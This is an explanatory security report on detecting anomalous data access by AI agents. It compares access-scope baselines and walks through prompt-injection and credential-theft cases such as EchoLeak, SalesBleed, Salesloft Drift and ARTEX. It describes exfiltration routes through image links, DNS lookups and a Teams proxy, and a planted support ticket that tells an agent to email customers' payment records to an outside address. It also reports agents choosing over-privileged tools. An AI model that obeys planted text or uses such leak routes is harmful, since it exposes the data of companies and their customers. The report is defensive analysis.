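# Anomalous data access by AI agents: prompt injection, stolen credentials, misconfiguration, and detection by access-scope baselines

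## What an agent's access scope is and when access is anomalous

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools, such as database queries or email. Companies use agents to work on customer complaints or failing software builds, and most of that work involves reading company data. An agent's data access is anomalous when it departs from the agent's access-scope baseline, which is a description of what the agent normally reads and does. A security team can learn a baseline from records of past use or write one from the agent's purpose. A departure from the baseline may mean that an attacker is steering the agent or using its login, or that someone gave the agent an unusual task.

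Companies have long run software under its own accounts and monitored those accounts. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, point out that a conventional service account runs a stable program against resources fixed in advance, whereas an agent turns a plain-language goal into calls and picks its tools as it goes, and what it reads along the way influences its next step. An agent's normal behaviour is therefore likely to be wider, less regular and harder to describe than a nightly backup job's.

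### One task, from request to log line

Suppose an online shop runs a support agent with tools for tickets, orders, payments, email and the company's file store. Customer 4417 writes that the shop charged her twice for one order.

The agent reads her ticket and produces a tool call, a structured request containing the name of a tool and its arguments. Here, the tool is the payments tool and the argument is the number 4417. The model has no direct connection to the payment system, so the software around it attaches a credential and sends the request. The payment system checks that the credential covers reading payments and returns two records. Those records go into the model's context, the text it works from, next to the customer's message. The agent then looks up the order, confirms that there is only one, and sends a reply that passes the case to the refunds desk. The trace of the run is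 the ordered record of all these calls, with their arguments and results.

Meanwhile the payment system has written a line to its log, something like this:

`2026-10-05 09:14:22 | support-agent | payments.list | customer=4417 | 2 records | allowed`

Agents often connect to outside data and tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* describes how a company exposes its data through an MCP server and an AI application connects to that server as an MCP client. Under the Model Context Protocol (2026) specification, a protected server accepts requests that carry access tokens, which a separate authorization server issues.

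The credential is usually a bearer token, which works for whoever holds it. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines a bearer token as one whose holders do not have to prove they have a cryptographic key. Static API keys, the long passwords that programs use, work the same way, and Surapani and colleagues note that the receiving system cannot distinguish the intended agent from a compromised one. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes an alternative, proof-of-possession tokens, which require a fresh signature with a private key for every use, so a copied token is useless on its own.

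The token is issued under an OAuth grant, a standing permission that lets one application act on data in another. The grant lists permissions such as "read files", but it does not specify the task, the documents the task concerns or who may receive the result. Surapani and colleagues raise this shortcoming several times.

The name "support-agent" in the log line belongs to a service principal, the account an application or agent uses to sign in. Microsoft describes it as the identity of an application instance within one organisation's directory. In the company's Entra directory, agents now have their own type of service principal, and according to Microsoft the sign-in and audit logs show the individual agent as the acting client. But according to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared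 API keys. If the shop's support agent shared a key with a reporting script, both would appear under one name in the log, and nobody could tell from that name alone what the support agent normally does.

The line also lacks any reference to the ticket that led to the call, and a baseline can use only the fields that somebody chose to record. Surapani and colleagues list what a fuller audit record would hold: the instruction behind the call, the permissions in force at the time and who delegated them, the arguments, the data returned, the decision to allow or refuse, and links from the call to the content that prompted it. Those links are the most expensive part to store and search. Surapani and colleagues also cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace an agent's actions to a responsible person across all their systems.

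### Granted, needed and observed scope

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) treats an agent's authority as a set of pairs of an operation and a resource, such as "read" and "payments of customer 4417". Sets of these pairs can define three kinds of scope for the same agent.

The granted scope is all the data and operations that the agent's permissions allow. The support agent can access every customer's tickets, orders and payments, access the whole file store, and send email to any address. The needed scope is the part of the granted scope that the task requires. For the double charge, that is one ticket, one order, one customer's payments and one reply. The observed scope is what the agent has used over a past period. Suppose that in the last three months it has handled about sixty customers a day, all with open tickets, has written only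 to people who had written first, and has never opened the file store.

Granted scope is usually much larger than needed scope. Parkinson and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant on GitHub. If the user signs in with an older type of token that covers repositories in general, the assistant gets roughly 40 tools, and they work on all the repositories open to that user. Sixteen of the tools can make changes. To summarise one repository's open issues, it needs only two read-only tools on that repository. They also cite one vendor's analysis of cloud systems, in which identities used 1% of their permissions. This figure fits the GitHub case, but it is weak evidence about agents because it comes from a single vendor and covers identities of all kinds.

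Cutting the permissions down to what one task needs could leave the agent unable to do the next. A user who has read the summary may ask the assistant to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, and then turn to another repository. Permissions that suffice for every task an agent handles will often exceed what any single task requires. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) traces the problem to the model, which can stand in for many different programs, so there is no fixed program whose permissions an administrator could work out beforehand. The paper also observes that, in practice, an agent typically has access to all its tools whether or not the current task calls for them.

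In April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues wrote that an agent that has authenticated to an MCP server implicitly gains access to every tool on that server, with no separate check for each. The July revision of the protocol includes a procedure that lets an agent start with narrow permissions and request more when a call requires them. Surapani and colleagues, who describe the procedure, found no evidence of how widely it is used.

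The granted scope can also vary with the person using the agent. According to Microsoft, an agent that runs by itself obtains tokens in its own name, whereas an agent that a person calls can obtain user tokens. If the shop's support agent ran with user tokens from the staff who called it, a manager's request could open records that a trainee's could not, and the agent would have several granted scopes.

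Needed scope is the hardest of the three to determine because no system records it. Administrators can look up permissions and find past use in logs, but what a task requires is a matter of judgement. *SkillScope* (2026) defines an action as over-privileged when it falls outside the authority conveyed by the user's prompt or is unnecessary for completing the task, so the same action can be legitimate in one run and excessive in the next. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from the purpose for which an organisation deployed the agent and checks the user's request against that purpose, since the user may be mistaken or malicious.

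The access a request requires can differ from the access the agent's job requires. If an employee of the shop asks the support agent for the home address of a former partner, the agent has to read the address to complete the request, but nothing about its job requires it to do so. When the two differ, the job is the useful standard for detecting misuse, so "task" has to mean a task that falls within the agent's job.

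Anyone with the logs can compute observed scope, but the result depends heavily on the level of detail. If scope is recorded by individual customer, almost every read is new, because the customer usually hasn't complained before. The same reads are routine if scope is recorded as "payments of a customer with an open ticket". A set of pairs also omits amounts, times and order, which are often what changes.

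### Forbidden, unneeded, unusual and harmful access

People who discuss anomalous access tend to conflate four judgements. Access is forbidden if it is outside the granted scope, so the system refuses it. It is permitted but unneeded if it is within the granted scope but outside the needed scope. It is unusual if it differs from the observed scope in kind or amount. It is harmful if it damages the company or the people the data is about, which depends on who ends up with the data and what they do with it.

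The support agent can produce most of the combinations:

| What happens | Forbidden | Unneeded | Unusual | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the payments of customer 4417, who has a ticket about them | no | no | no | no |
| On every ticket, the agent also opens the customer's full order history | no | yes | no | not by itself |
| The agent reads a year of refunds for the annual audit | no | no | yes | no |
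| A thief with the agent's token reads one customer's payments | no | yes | no | yes |
| The agent calls the payroll system, which refuses | yes | yes | yes | no |

The audit and the theft are opposite cases. In the audit, the finance department asks in late December for a list of the year's large refunds, and the agent reads 11,000 payment records in an hour. It has never done anything similar. Finance is entitled to the list, and the agent can't produce it without reading the records. Any baseline that includes how much the agent reads should flag this run, but the alarm would be false.

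The thief reads the payments of one customer who happens to have an open ticket. In the log format above, this appears as another line with the same account, the same tool and two or three records. The "allowed" at the end of the line is technically correct because the token was valid and covered the read, although no one at the shop authorised the thief. A log that also recorded the caller's network address might reveal the theft.

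Agents often use access they are permitted but don't need, even when no attacker is involved. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, in which 6 of the agents chose a tool with more privilege than necessary in over 30% of cases. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) adds that such choices become more frequent after a tool has failed. A baseline learned from past use will include this excess access and count it as normal.

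The operator also draws the line between forbidden and unneeded access, because narrower permissions turn some unneeded access into forbidden access, which a plain permission check can stop. Surapani and colleagues illustrate this with an invented calendar assistant whose user wants a summary of the week's meetings. One invitation contains an instruction to send salary information to an outside address. In their design, the assistant gets permission only to read that week's calendar, and only for this task, so the system refuses both the call to the personnel database and the outgoing email without having to recognise the instruction as an attack. Under broad standing permissions like those in the GitHub case, the same two calls could go through as permitted but unneeded.

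Even with narrower grants, permission checks evaluate each call separately. They allow each of the 11,000 reads in the audit, and would do so even if a thief made them. Surapani and colleagues compared ten families of security mechanism and found none that limits how much information an agent gathers over a whole run relative to what its task required. The best argument for keeping a baseline is that it can cover a whole run or month rather than a single call. But a baseline measures only how unusual access is, so its alarms are worth reading only if unusual and harmful access overlap enough.

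### Three causes

Access can go outside the needed scope for three largely unrelated reasons: prompt injection, stolen credentials, and misconfiguration. Prompt injection is text that makes an agent follow instructions its operator or user did not give. It is indirect when the text is in content the agent reads, such as a customer's ticket, and the agent then makes the attacker's calls with its own valid credential. With stolen credentials, someone else uses the agent's token, and the agent may not even be running. With misconfiguration, the operator has granted the agent more access than it needs, and the agent uses some of the excess without any attacker being involved.

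Copty and colleagues class a planted instruction that the agent ignores as only an attempt, because the agent's behaviour has not changed. Monitoring data access would not detect such an attempt.

The payment system may log the same line whether a successful call resulted from prompt injection, stolen credentials or misconfiguration: support-agent, payments.list, allowed. A baseline can record the account, tool, data, amount, time and order of calls, so detection depends on whether the cause changes any of these.

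## How prompt injection changes what an agent reads

To steal data through indirect prompt injection, an attacker needs only a mailbox or server that can receive the data and a way to write something the agent will read. The attacker doesn't need the agent's credential or an account at the company. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with only these capabilities, who doesn't know beforehand which files the victim has or how the victim has set up the agent's tools.

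### From planted text to outgoing data

Anyone can open a ticket at the online shop, and the support agent reads every ticket. An attacker could complain about a late parcel and add a fake internal procedure that requires sending forty other customers' recent payment records to an outside address for checking. For other agents, the attacker could put the same text in an email, a shared document or a web page. The text has no effect until an agent fetches it during a normal task.

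When the agent reads the ticket, the paragraph enters the model's context as part of a tool result. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) explains why the model may then act on it. The software around the model joins the operator's instructions, the user's request and all tool results into one sequence of text. Only special markers at the start and end of each part separate a customer's words from the operator's, and the model processes the whole sequence in the same way. Developers have trained the model to follow instructions in plain language, and it is likely to do so wherever the instructions come from.

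If the model follows the paragraph, the run continues like any other. Put together from the logs of the ticket, payment and email systems, it might look like this:

```
11:02:10 | support-agent | tickets.read  | ticket=8812          | 1 record   | allowed
11:02:14 | support-agent | payments.list | 40 customers         | 96 records | allowed
11:02:21 | support-agent | email.send    | checks@example.net   | 1 message  | allowed
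```

All three calls pass their checks because they carry the agent's own valid token and fall within its granted scope. None of the three systems receives the sentence that prompted the call. Security researchers call a program in this position a confused deputy, because it uses its own legitimate authority for someone who lacks it.

Zhao and colleagues blame two gaps in MCP for this. Text that an agent retrieves can directly influence which tool it calls next, and the protocol doesn't restrict the agent to the access its current task needs. Adding that restriction would stop the last two calls in the log, as narrow permissions did in the calendar example.

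An agent can also leak data without using a tool to send it. If the agent's answer contains an image whose web address includes the stolen data, the program that displays the answer will request the image and so send the data to the attacker's server. This request isn't a tool call, so it won't appear in the trace of the run.

### EchoLeak

Researchers demonstrated this kind of leak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions from their company's data. For each question, Copilot searches the employee's mailbox, files, internal sites and Teams chats and puts the relevant material in the model's context. In January 2025, Aim Security's research group, Aim Labs, reported to Microsoft that a single email from outside the company could make Copilot leak that context. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is the group's own account.

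The attack began with a long email to an employee. It worked only if Copilot's search retrieved the email when the employee asked about something else, so Aim Labs divided the email into sections on common office subjects, such as onboarding and leave, and repeated the same instructions in each. Microsoft had a classifier meant to catch planted instructions before they reached the model. The email got past it because the text seemed to address the employee and never mentioned an AI.

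When the employee later asked Copilot about one of these subjects, the search returned part of the email along with company documents. The model followed the email's instructions, picking the most sensitive item in its context and writing it into a web address on the attacker's server.

Someone or something still had to open that address. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but its filter missed an alternative way of writing links in Markdown, the notation used to format the answers. The same notation works for images, which a browser loads without a click. The browser could load images only from approved domains. These didn't include the attacker's server, but they did include a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address passed to it. The browser contacted Teams, which contacted the attacker's server, and the secret arrived as part of the address.

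The email also contained a request not to mention the email in the answer. Reddy and Gujral (2025) note in *EchoLeak* that the employee would have seen nothing more suspicious than a broken link or image.

Copilot did not have to exceed the employee's permissions. According to Ravia, the attack could leak anything in the context, including the chat history and the documents Copilot had retrieved, so it could work without any reads beyond those the employee's question had already caused. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from outside the organisation makes the model use data from inside it without the user's consent. He considers this the core warning sign, because the email's wording could pass for ordinary instructions to a colleague.

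Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and disclosed it on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711. It rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Reddy and Gujral report no evidence that attackers exploited EchoLeak, and Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected. That assurance comes from Microsoft itself, but Microsoft also ran the Teams service that carried the data out in the final version of the attack, so it was better placed than its customers to check.

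The discoverers have given contradictory answers about whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia said no administrator setting would have prevented the attack, while the Q&A in Aim Labs' *EchoLeak* says organisations could configure Copilot to ignore external emails. If that setting worked, it would have kept the planted text out, but it would also have stopped Copilot from answering questions about emails from customers and suppliers.

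Willison (2025), commenting on the disclosure, called EchoLeak an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products. He calls the combination that makes these attacks possible the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text from attackers, and a way to send data out. EchoLeak's main addition was that it worked without anyone clicking.

### Flaws disclosed in 2026

The same combination appeared in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for agents that work with a company's customer records. The security company Zenity published the attack, which it named SalesBleed, on 24 September 2026. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) summarises and quotes Zenity's report.

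Many companies have a website form where potential customers leave their details, and Salesforce stores each entry directly as a record. Zenity's researchers put hidden instructions in such an entry. When an agent later processed the record, it queried the company's accounts for names and deal sizes and leaked them through the domain name system (DNS), which translates site names into network addresses. In such a leak, the stolen data forms part of a site name, and looking up the name is enough to send the data to whoever runs the domain's name server. Salesforce had a control that removed untrusted links from an agent's output, but the technique evaded it.

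Unlike in EchoLeak, the agent in SalesBleed made extra queries with its own tool, so a log of those queries would have contained reads that had little to do with processing a new lead. Zenity pointed out that the planted text could have requested anything the query tool could reach, which typically includes all accounts and contacts. Salesforce learned of the flaw in June and fixed it on 18 August by repairing the link control. The repair blocks the route by which data could leave, but if an agent still followed planted text, it would still make the extra queries. Poireault reports no attack on a real customer.

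Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), dated 4 June, records another Copilot flaw, which let an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. Microsoft classifies it as command injection, an older and broader category than prompt injection. The record is therefore good evidence that Copilot could leak data again a year after EchoLeak, but weaker evidence that planted text was the cause.

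### How many tools can take part

To find out how common the necessary tools are, Zhao and colleagues collected 1,360 public MCP servers with 12,230 tools and looked for three abilities: fetching text that an outsider could have written, reading private data, and sending text out. A language model first sorted the tools by their descriptions and marked 5,666 as potentially risky. The researchers then ran tools in a real client program and checked the results by hand.

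This confirmed 1,062 tools (8.7% of the total) on 370 servers (27.2%). Of these tools, 487 could fetch outside text, 406 could read private data and 190 could send data out. Only two tools could do all three, but an agent is often connected to several servers, and it can do all three if it has one tool of each kind. The 8.7% is probably an underestimate for the servers surveyed, because about 30% of them required accounts or tokens that the researchers could not easily obtain, and others failed to run.

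Zhao and colleagues also built ten chains from popular tools and tried them in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, set to run without asking the user for confirmation. In each run, a user made a routine request, such as fetching a web page, and the page contained planted instructions. Nine of the ten chains leaked data at least once in ten runs, but only 36 of the 100 runs succeeded. The most reliable chain, which fetched a web page, read a local file and sent it by Gmail, worked eight times. The one that always failed led from a web page through a work-planning tool to the name of a folder in a music collection. The researchers suspect that it is hard to get a model to carry out such an odd combination.

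Leak rates varied widely by model. The tests used the chain of web page, file and Gmail, with three wordings of the planted text and up to five client programs. Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked data in 53 of 75 runs and DeepSeek-R1 in 45 of 60, while GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet leaked none in 75 runs each. But the three wordings were fixed, and a real attacker can revise a text that fails.

### How often agents follow planted text

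Most recent measurements of attack success use AgentDojo, a test environment that researchers also use to test many of the detectors discussed later. It simulates four workplaces: a bank, a travel booking service, a team chat on Slack, and an office with email, calendar and cloud storage. It includes 97 user tasks, such as summarising unread emails and forwarding the summary to a team leader, and 35 attacker goals, such as sending calendar events to an outside server. Pairing tasks and goals within each workplace gives more than 900 combinations.

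For each combination, AgentDojo inserts the planted text where an outsider's words would naturally appear, such as the body of an email. The agent then works on the user's task with simulated tools. A program checks the simulated workplace afterwards and counts the attack as successful only if the attacker's action has happened, for example if the email is in the outbox. This check would miss an attack like EchoLeak, which leaks data through the displayed answer, so results on AgentDojo mainly concern injections that lead to additional tool calls.

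Hofer and colleagues took 80 of these combinations and used software to improve the planted text. In their most successful method, one language model writes candidate texts, another scores how far the agent followed each one, and the software drops the weak candidates and refines the rest. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, 45.2% of attacks succeeded. GPT-5 had resisted all three fixed wordings, but about 5% of these attacks succeeded against it, and the rate rose to 30% when the researchers counted success in any of four independent attempts. Four attempts at 5% could give at most 20%, so the two figures must count attempts differently.

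Texts that the software developed on small open models did not work on GPT-5, so an attacker would probably need to develop the text on GPT-5 itself. However, a text developed on several tasks often worked on tasks that weren't used to develop it, so an attacker who opens a ticket at the shop doesn't have to guess exactly what the agent will be doing when it reads the ticket.

Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *The Agent Knew*, also used AgentDojo and measured success rates of 11.7% for Gemma-4 and 28.5% for gpt-oss before adding their own defence. We can't use these rates to rank the two models against the ones Hofer and colleagues tested, because the attacks and tasks differ. Three of the four models are small, and GPT-5 is more than a year old, so none of the rates applies directly to the newest large models.

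| Model | Attack success on AgentDojo | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% | Hofer and colleagues |
| gpt-oss-20b | 28.5% | Fayyazi and colleagues |
| Gemma-4-26B | 11.7% | Fayyazi and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | about 5% | Hofer and colleagues |

Even a 5% success rate would be high for the shop, because an attacker can submit tickets for free. If attempts were independent, twenty of them would have about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

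### Four kinds of trace

A successful injection can change different things in the record of an agent's access, depending on what the attacker wants and how the data leaves. The shop's support agent could produce each of the following traces after reading a planted ticket:

| Trace | What the agent does | What the log has to contain to reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| A resource it has never used | Opens supplier contracts in the file store | The tools and resources used |
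| A usual resource in unusual volume | Reads the payments of 900 customers | The number of records per run |
| A usual resource whose content goes to a new recipient | Emails one customer's payments to an address unconnected with any ticket | The recipient, and who has written to the shop |
| Usual access throughout | Reads the payments of another customer with an open ticket and includes them in its reply to the attacker | Which ticket each read was for, and whose ticket it was |

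Access to a resource the agent has never used is the easiest to notice. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a user asks for recent social media posts about a conference, and a planted post leads the agent to open a local configuration file containing API keys. Searching for posts never requires that file. An attacker who doesn't know the agent's habits can hardly avoid causing such an unusual read if the valuable data is somewhere the agent doesn't normally go. But a coding agent routinely opens configuration files, so the same read would not stand out.

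One of the ten chains shows how prompt injection can change the volume of data an agent reads. All three of its tools came from a single Microsoft 365 server. The agent read an email with planted instructions, then listed older emails and sent them out. Its job included reading email but not going through old messages. SalesBleed may also involve a change in volume, depending on how many accounts an agent normally looks up for a new lead. However, the attacker decides how much to take and can stay below any volume threshold by taking only a few records at a time.

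A log shows a new recipient only if it covers outgoing data, and sometimes there is no address to record. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* describes an attack by the security company Check Point in which ChatGPT read a victim's email through the connected Gmail account, which it was allowed to do, and passed the contents to the attacker's session during an ordinary reply. The data travelled through descriptive fields in an internal store of software packages. Different users' workspaces were supposed to be separate, but they could all read and write to this store. A log of Gmail access would have shown a user's assistant reading that user's mail. OpenAI has since closed this route.

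In EchoLeak, the agent's data access could look normal throughout, since the employee's own question had already brought the documents into the context. The same is nearly true of ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature that *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes. A crafted email contained invisible instructions to find sensitive data in the user's inbox and then visit a web address that included that data. Research agents routinely search connected inboxes and open unfamiliar web pages. The researchers reported that the attack worked every time in repeated controlled tests. Because the request to the attacker's address came from the provider's servers, the company's own browser and device logs could miss it completely.

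## How stolen credentials are used to read data as the agent

An attacker who holds an agent's credential can send requests to the payment system from any computer, without having to persuade the model of anything. Prompt injection fails whenever the model ignores the planted text, but a stolen bearer token usually works until it expires or someone revokes it.

### Why agents' credentials are easy to steal

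An agent needs a credential for each protected system it reads, and many of these credentials are stored in plain text files on the machine where the agent runs. GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked secrets, found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub and verified that 2,117 of them worked.

Coding agents create further copies of credentials. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the developer before it runs a command. If the developer chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", it saves the exact command in a settings file, including any password in it. According to Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub*, the security company Apiiro found 104,185 public copies of this file, which exposed 2,539 secrets. Claude Code sets Git, the program that tracks code changes, to ignore the file, but that setting stays on the developer's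 machine when the project is copied elsewhere. Programs that scan for leaks often miss these secrets because they look for the typical format of a key, and a password typed into a database command can be an ordinary word.

Prompt injection can lead to a stolen credential. Microsoft found that a version of Claude Code that runs automatically on GitHub projects could expose secrets when it processed comments and other text from outsiders. The agent's shell commands ran without access to the secrets, but its file-reading tool lacked this protection and could open a system file containing the agent's API key. An attacker who obtained the key could then use it without the agent.

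How long a stolen credential remains useful depends on its type. An OAuth access token often expires after about an hour, but an application that runs unattended usually also holds a refresh token, which it exchanges for new access tokens. A thief who has the refresh token can often do the same. A static API key may have no expiry date.

A second factor usually doesn't protect these credentials either. When an employee signs in from an unfamiliar computer, the company can require confirmation on a phone, but an agent that works at night has nobody to confirm its sign-in. Biometric Update's *Microsoft traces automated Azure destruction to compromised machine identities* describes an intrusion into Azure, Microsoft's cloud, in which the attacker used two stolen service principals. The attacker used one to explore the victim's systems in more than 300 successful operations over about 15.5 hours,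 and the other to attempt more than 150 operations in 35 minutes to delete resources or collect further credentials. Many of those attempts succeeded because the victim had given the account broad roles. Neither account belonged to an AI agent, but an agent's service principal would be exposed in the same way if it relied on a similar secret.

### Theft and replay

Suppose a developer at the online shop uploads the support agent's configuration file, which contains the payment system's token, to a public repository. She deletes the file a minute later, but Git keeps the old version, so anyone who searches the project's history can still recover the token.

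*AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a GitGuardian test of how well an AI agent finds credentials left in a code repository. GitGuardian hid nine credentials in a simulated repository, some of them in old versions and side branches, and gave it to an agent that had no dedicated secret scanner. In every run in which the agent investigated the repository, it found eight of the nine, including a key that the next change had removed. It started looking for secrets within 6 to 13 seconds, even when the prompt asked only for a general security review. The model declined to use the credentials it found, so the test measured only its ability to find them.

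The thief next checks that the token works, usually with a harmless request such as asking which account it belongs to. Amazon recovered records from a credential theft campaign in October and November 2026 in which operators told their agents to grade each stolen credential by whether it worked and what it could reach, according to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*. The thief then lists the available data and copies what looks valuable.

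With two extra fields for the caller's network address and client software, the payment system's log might contain these lines:

```
10-05 09:14:22 | support-agent | 198.51.100.7 | shop-agent/2.3  | payments.list | 2 records      | allowed
10-06 03:41:09 | support-agent | 203.0.113.50 | python-requests | payments.list | 48,210 records | allowed
```

The account and the permission decision are the same in both lines because the payment system derives both from the token. The address, client, hour and volume differ, but each is a less reliable sign of theft than this example suggests. An agent that runs in a public cloud may change its address often, and a thief can rent a server in the same cloud. The caller supplies the client name, so a thief who knows the usual name can copy it. If the agent answers customers at all hours, no hour is unusual. The thief can also keep the volume low, as can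 an attacker who plants text.

The agent's own record of its work is harder for the thief to fake. If the shop stores a trace of each run, the thief's read appears in the payment system's log but in no trace, while a read caused by a planted ticket appears in both.

### The Salesloft Drift theft

Drift is a chatbot that companies put on their websites. Its maker, the sales software company Salesloft, held OAuth tokens that connected the chatbot to its customers' accounts in other systems, including Salesforce. In August 2025 an attacker who had broken into Salesloft used these tokens to read the customers' data.

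Google's threat researchers published the first detailed account, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which dates the thefts from 8 August to at least 18 August. The attacker counted the accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases in a company's Salesforce system, exported large volumes of data, and then searched the copies for passwords and for keys to other services. Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to The Hacker News (2025). The attacker also used tokens from Drift's email integration to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

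Cloudflare (2025), one of the victims, provides network services for websites and published a log of the theft timed to the second. It used Drift to let website visitors contact it and Salesforce to manage its support cases. On 12 August at 22:14 UTC, the attacker signed in to Cloudflare's Salesforce system with the Drift integration's credential. One second later, the attacker requested a list of every object type in the system.

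The attacker took five days to prepare. On the second day they looked up which fields a support case has and ran a broad query on the cases. On 14 August they counted accounts, contacts and users, queried the history of the teams working on cases, and checked that they were in the live system and not a test copy. They also looked up the system's limits on API use. Cloudflare believes they did this to avoid detection. After more than two days of inactivity, they counted the cases.

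On 17 August the attacker signed in from a new address at 11:11:23 and started a bulk export 33 seconds later. By 11:15:18 they had the text of Cloudflare's support cases, and at 11:15:42 they deleted the export job to hide what they had done. Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from the remaining logs.

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the Drift tokens on 20 August but did not notify Cloudflare until 23 August, eleven days after the first sign-in and six days after the export. Cloudflare says its response began with that notice. It then searched the stolen text and found 104 Cloudflare API tokens, which customers had apparently pasted into their support requests. Cloudflare found no suspicious use of the tokens and replaced them all.

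Cloudflare's log contains most of the changes one would expect from a stolen token:

| Field | What the attacker's activity looked like |
|---|---|
| Account | The Drift integration, as usual |
| Permission | Valid, so Salesforce returned the data |
| Source address | An Amazon cloud server during the preparation, a DigitalOcean server for the export |
| Client software | Names that included general Python tools and "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0" |
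| Hours | Evening, night and midday UTC |
| Objects | The list of all object types, users, organisation details, API limits, support cases |
| Volume | Small queries and counts at first, then the text of the cases in just over three minutes |

The objects requested are better evidence than the hours, since people can use a website's chatbot at any time. There is little reason for a chatbot that passes on visitors' messages to check whether it is in a live system or to count the company's users. An alarm on these small, odd requests could have come days before the export, while an alarm on volume would have left about three minutes to react. Cloudflare now recommends monitoring for large exports and unfamiliar sign-in locations, but it admits that logs of traffic between two outside services can be hard to capture.

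### A similar chain at Vercel

In April 2026, the cloud hosting company Vercel disclosed a breach that also began at a supplier of AI software. Trend Micro traces it to about February, when malware called Lumma Stealer infected Context.ai, the maker of an AI tool that a Vercel employee used. Context.ai blocked an intruder in its cloud systems in March. It later learned that the intruder had probably also taken OAuth tokens belonging to some of its users and had apparently used one to enter Vercel's Google Workspace, according to a statement quoted by The Hacker News (2026).

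According to Vercel's bulletin, quoted in Guardz's *Vercel Data Breach Driven by OAuth Compromise*, the attacker took over the employee's Google Workspace account and used it to reach some of Vercel's environment variables. These are settings a program reads when it runs, and they often include credentials. The attacker could read only the variables that Vercel had not marked as sensitive.

Vercel was not a customer of Context.ai, so a list of Vercel's official suppliers could have missed the connection. An employee granted the access, so reads made with such a token may appear under the employee's name. If they do, a baseline for only Vercel's own agents would not cover those reads.

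### ARTEX, where the attacker used the AI agent

In the ARTEX cases, the attacker used the AI agent. ARTEX is a program for penetration testing, or attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. The operator sets a goal, and agents based on language models plan and carry out the steps. Its author published it on GitHub on 26 July 2026, and criminals were using it within weeks, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026).

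Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (5 November 2026) reports that attackers used ARTEX to search GitHub for the secrets of OAuth applications. The attackers' agents then used the compromised applications to operate inside the organisations that had installed them.

In the fastest case, an agent found an application's client secret, which is its password, and used it to sign in to Microsoft's Entra directory as the application's service principal. Five minutes after the search of GitHub began, the agent was taking data from Azure Key Vault, where companies store passwords and encryption keys. Help Net Security adds that the agent's first batch of requests to Key Vault failed because they used the wrong version of the interface. About 28 seconds later, the agent succeeded with the right version, without human help.

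Help Net Security attributes this case to ARTEX, while Cybersecurity360's *Artex* says Microsoft attributes it only to agentic software in general. Either way, the company that leaked the secret had minutes to revoke it. The case is weaker evidence about thefts from AI agents, because a service principal can belong to any kind of application.

The log of such an attack has features that a human thief's might lack. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports that, according to Microsoft, attackers vary their addresses and client names, but ARTEX by default does not hide its bursts of varied requests and rapid retries. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre agrees that today's attack agents are noisy, and warns that later ones may not be. Bursts and retries should stand out if the stolen credential belongs to a nightly backup job. They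 would probably stand out less if it belongs to an AI agent, which also works at machine speed and retries when a tool returns an error.

### The theft of METR's key

An attacker obtained a key from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, by asking an agent for it. In March 2026, a METR researcher was running agents on a rented cloud server and controlling them through a web dashboard. The dashboard was meant to require a Google sign-in, but the researcher had built it with AI-generated code, and a flaw silently disabled this check and left the dashboard open to the internet for several days. METR (2026) suspects the attacker found it by searching newly registered websites for names that suggested AI agents.

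The attacker told an agent to reveal the API key it used to call its language model. They also installed their own login key on the server so they could return. Over three weeks, they used the stolen API key to consume about $600,000 worth of model use, which the model's developer had given METR for free.

The key gave access to publicly available models, and METR believes the attacker saw no sensitive data, so the loss was paid computing rather than company records. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports larger losses from stolen model access, which cost victims over $100,000 in a day and, at worst, $1 million in total.

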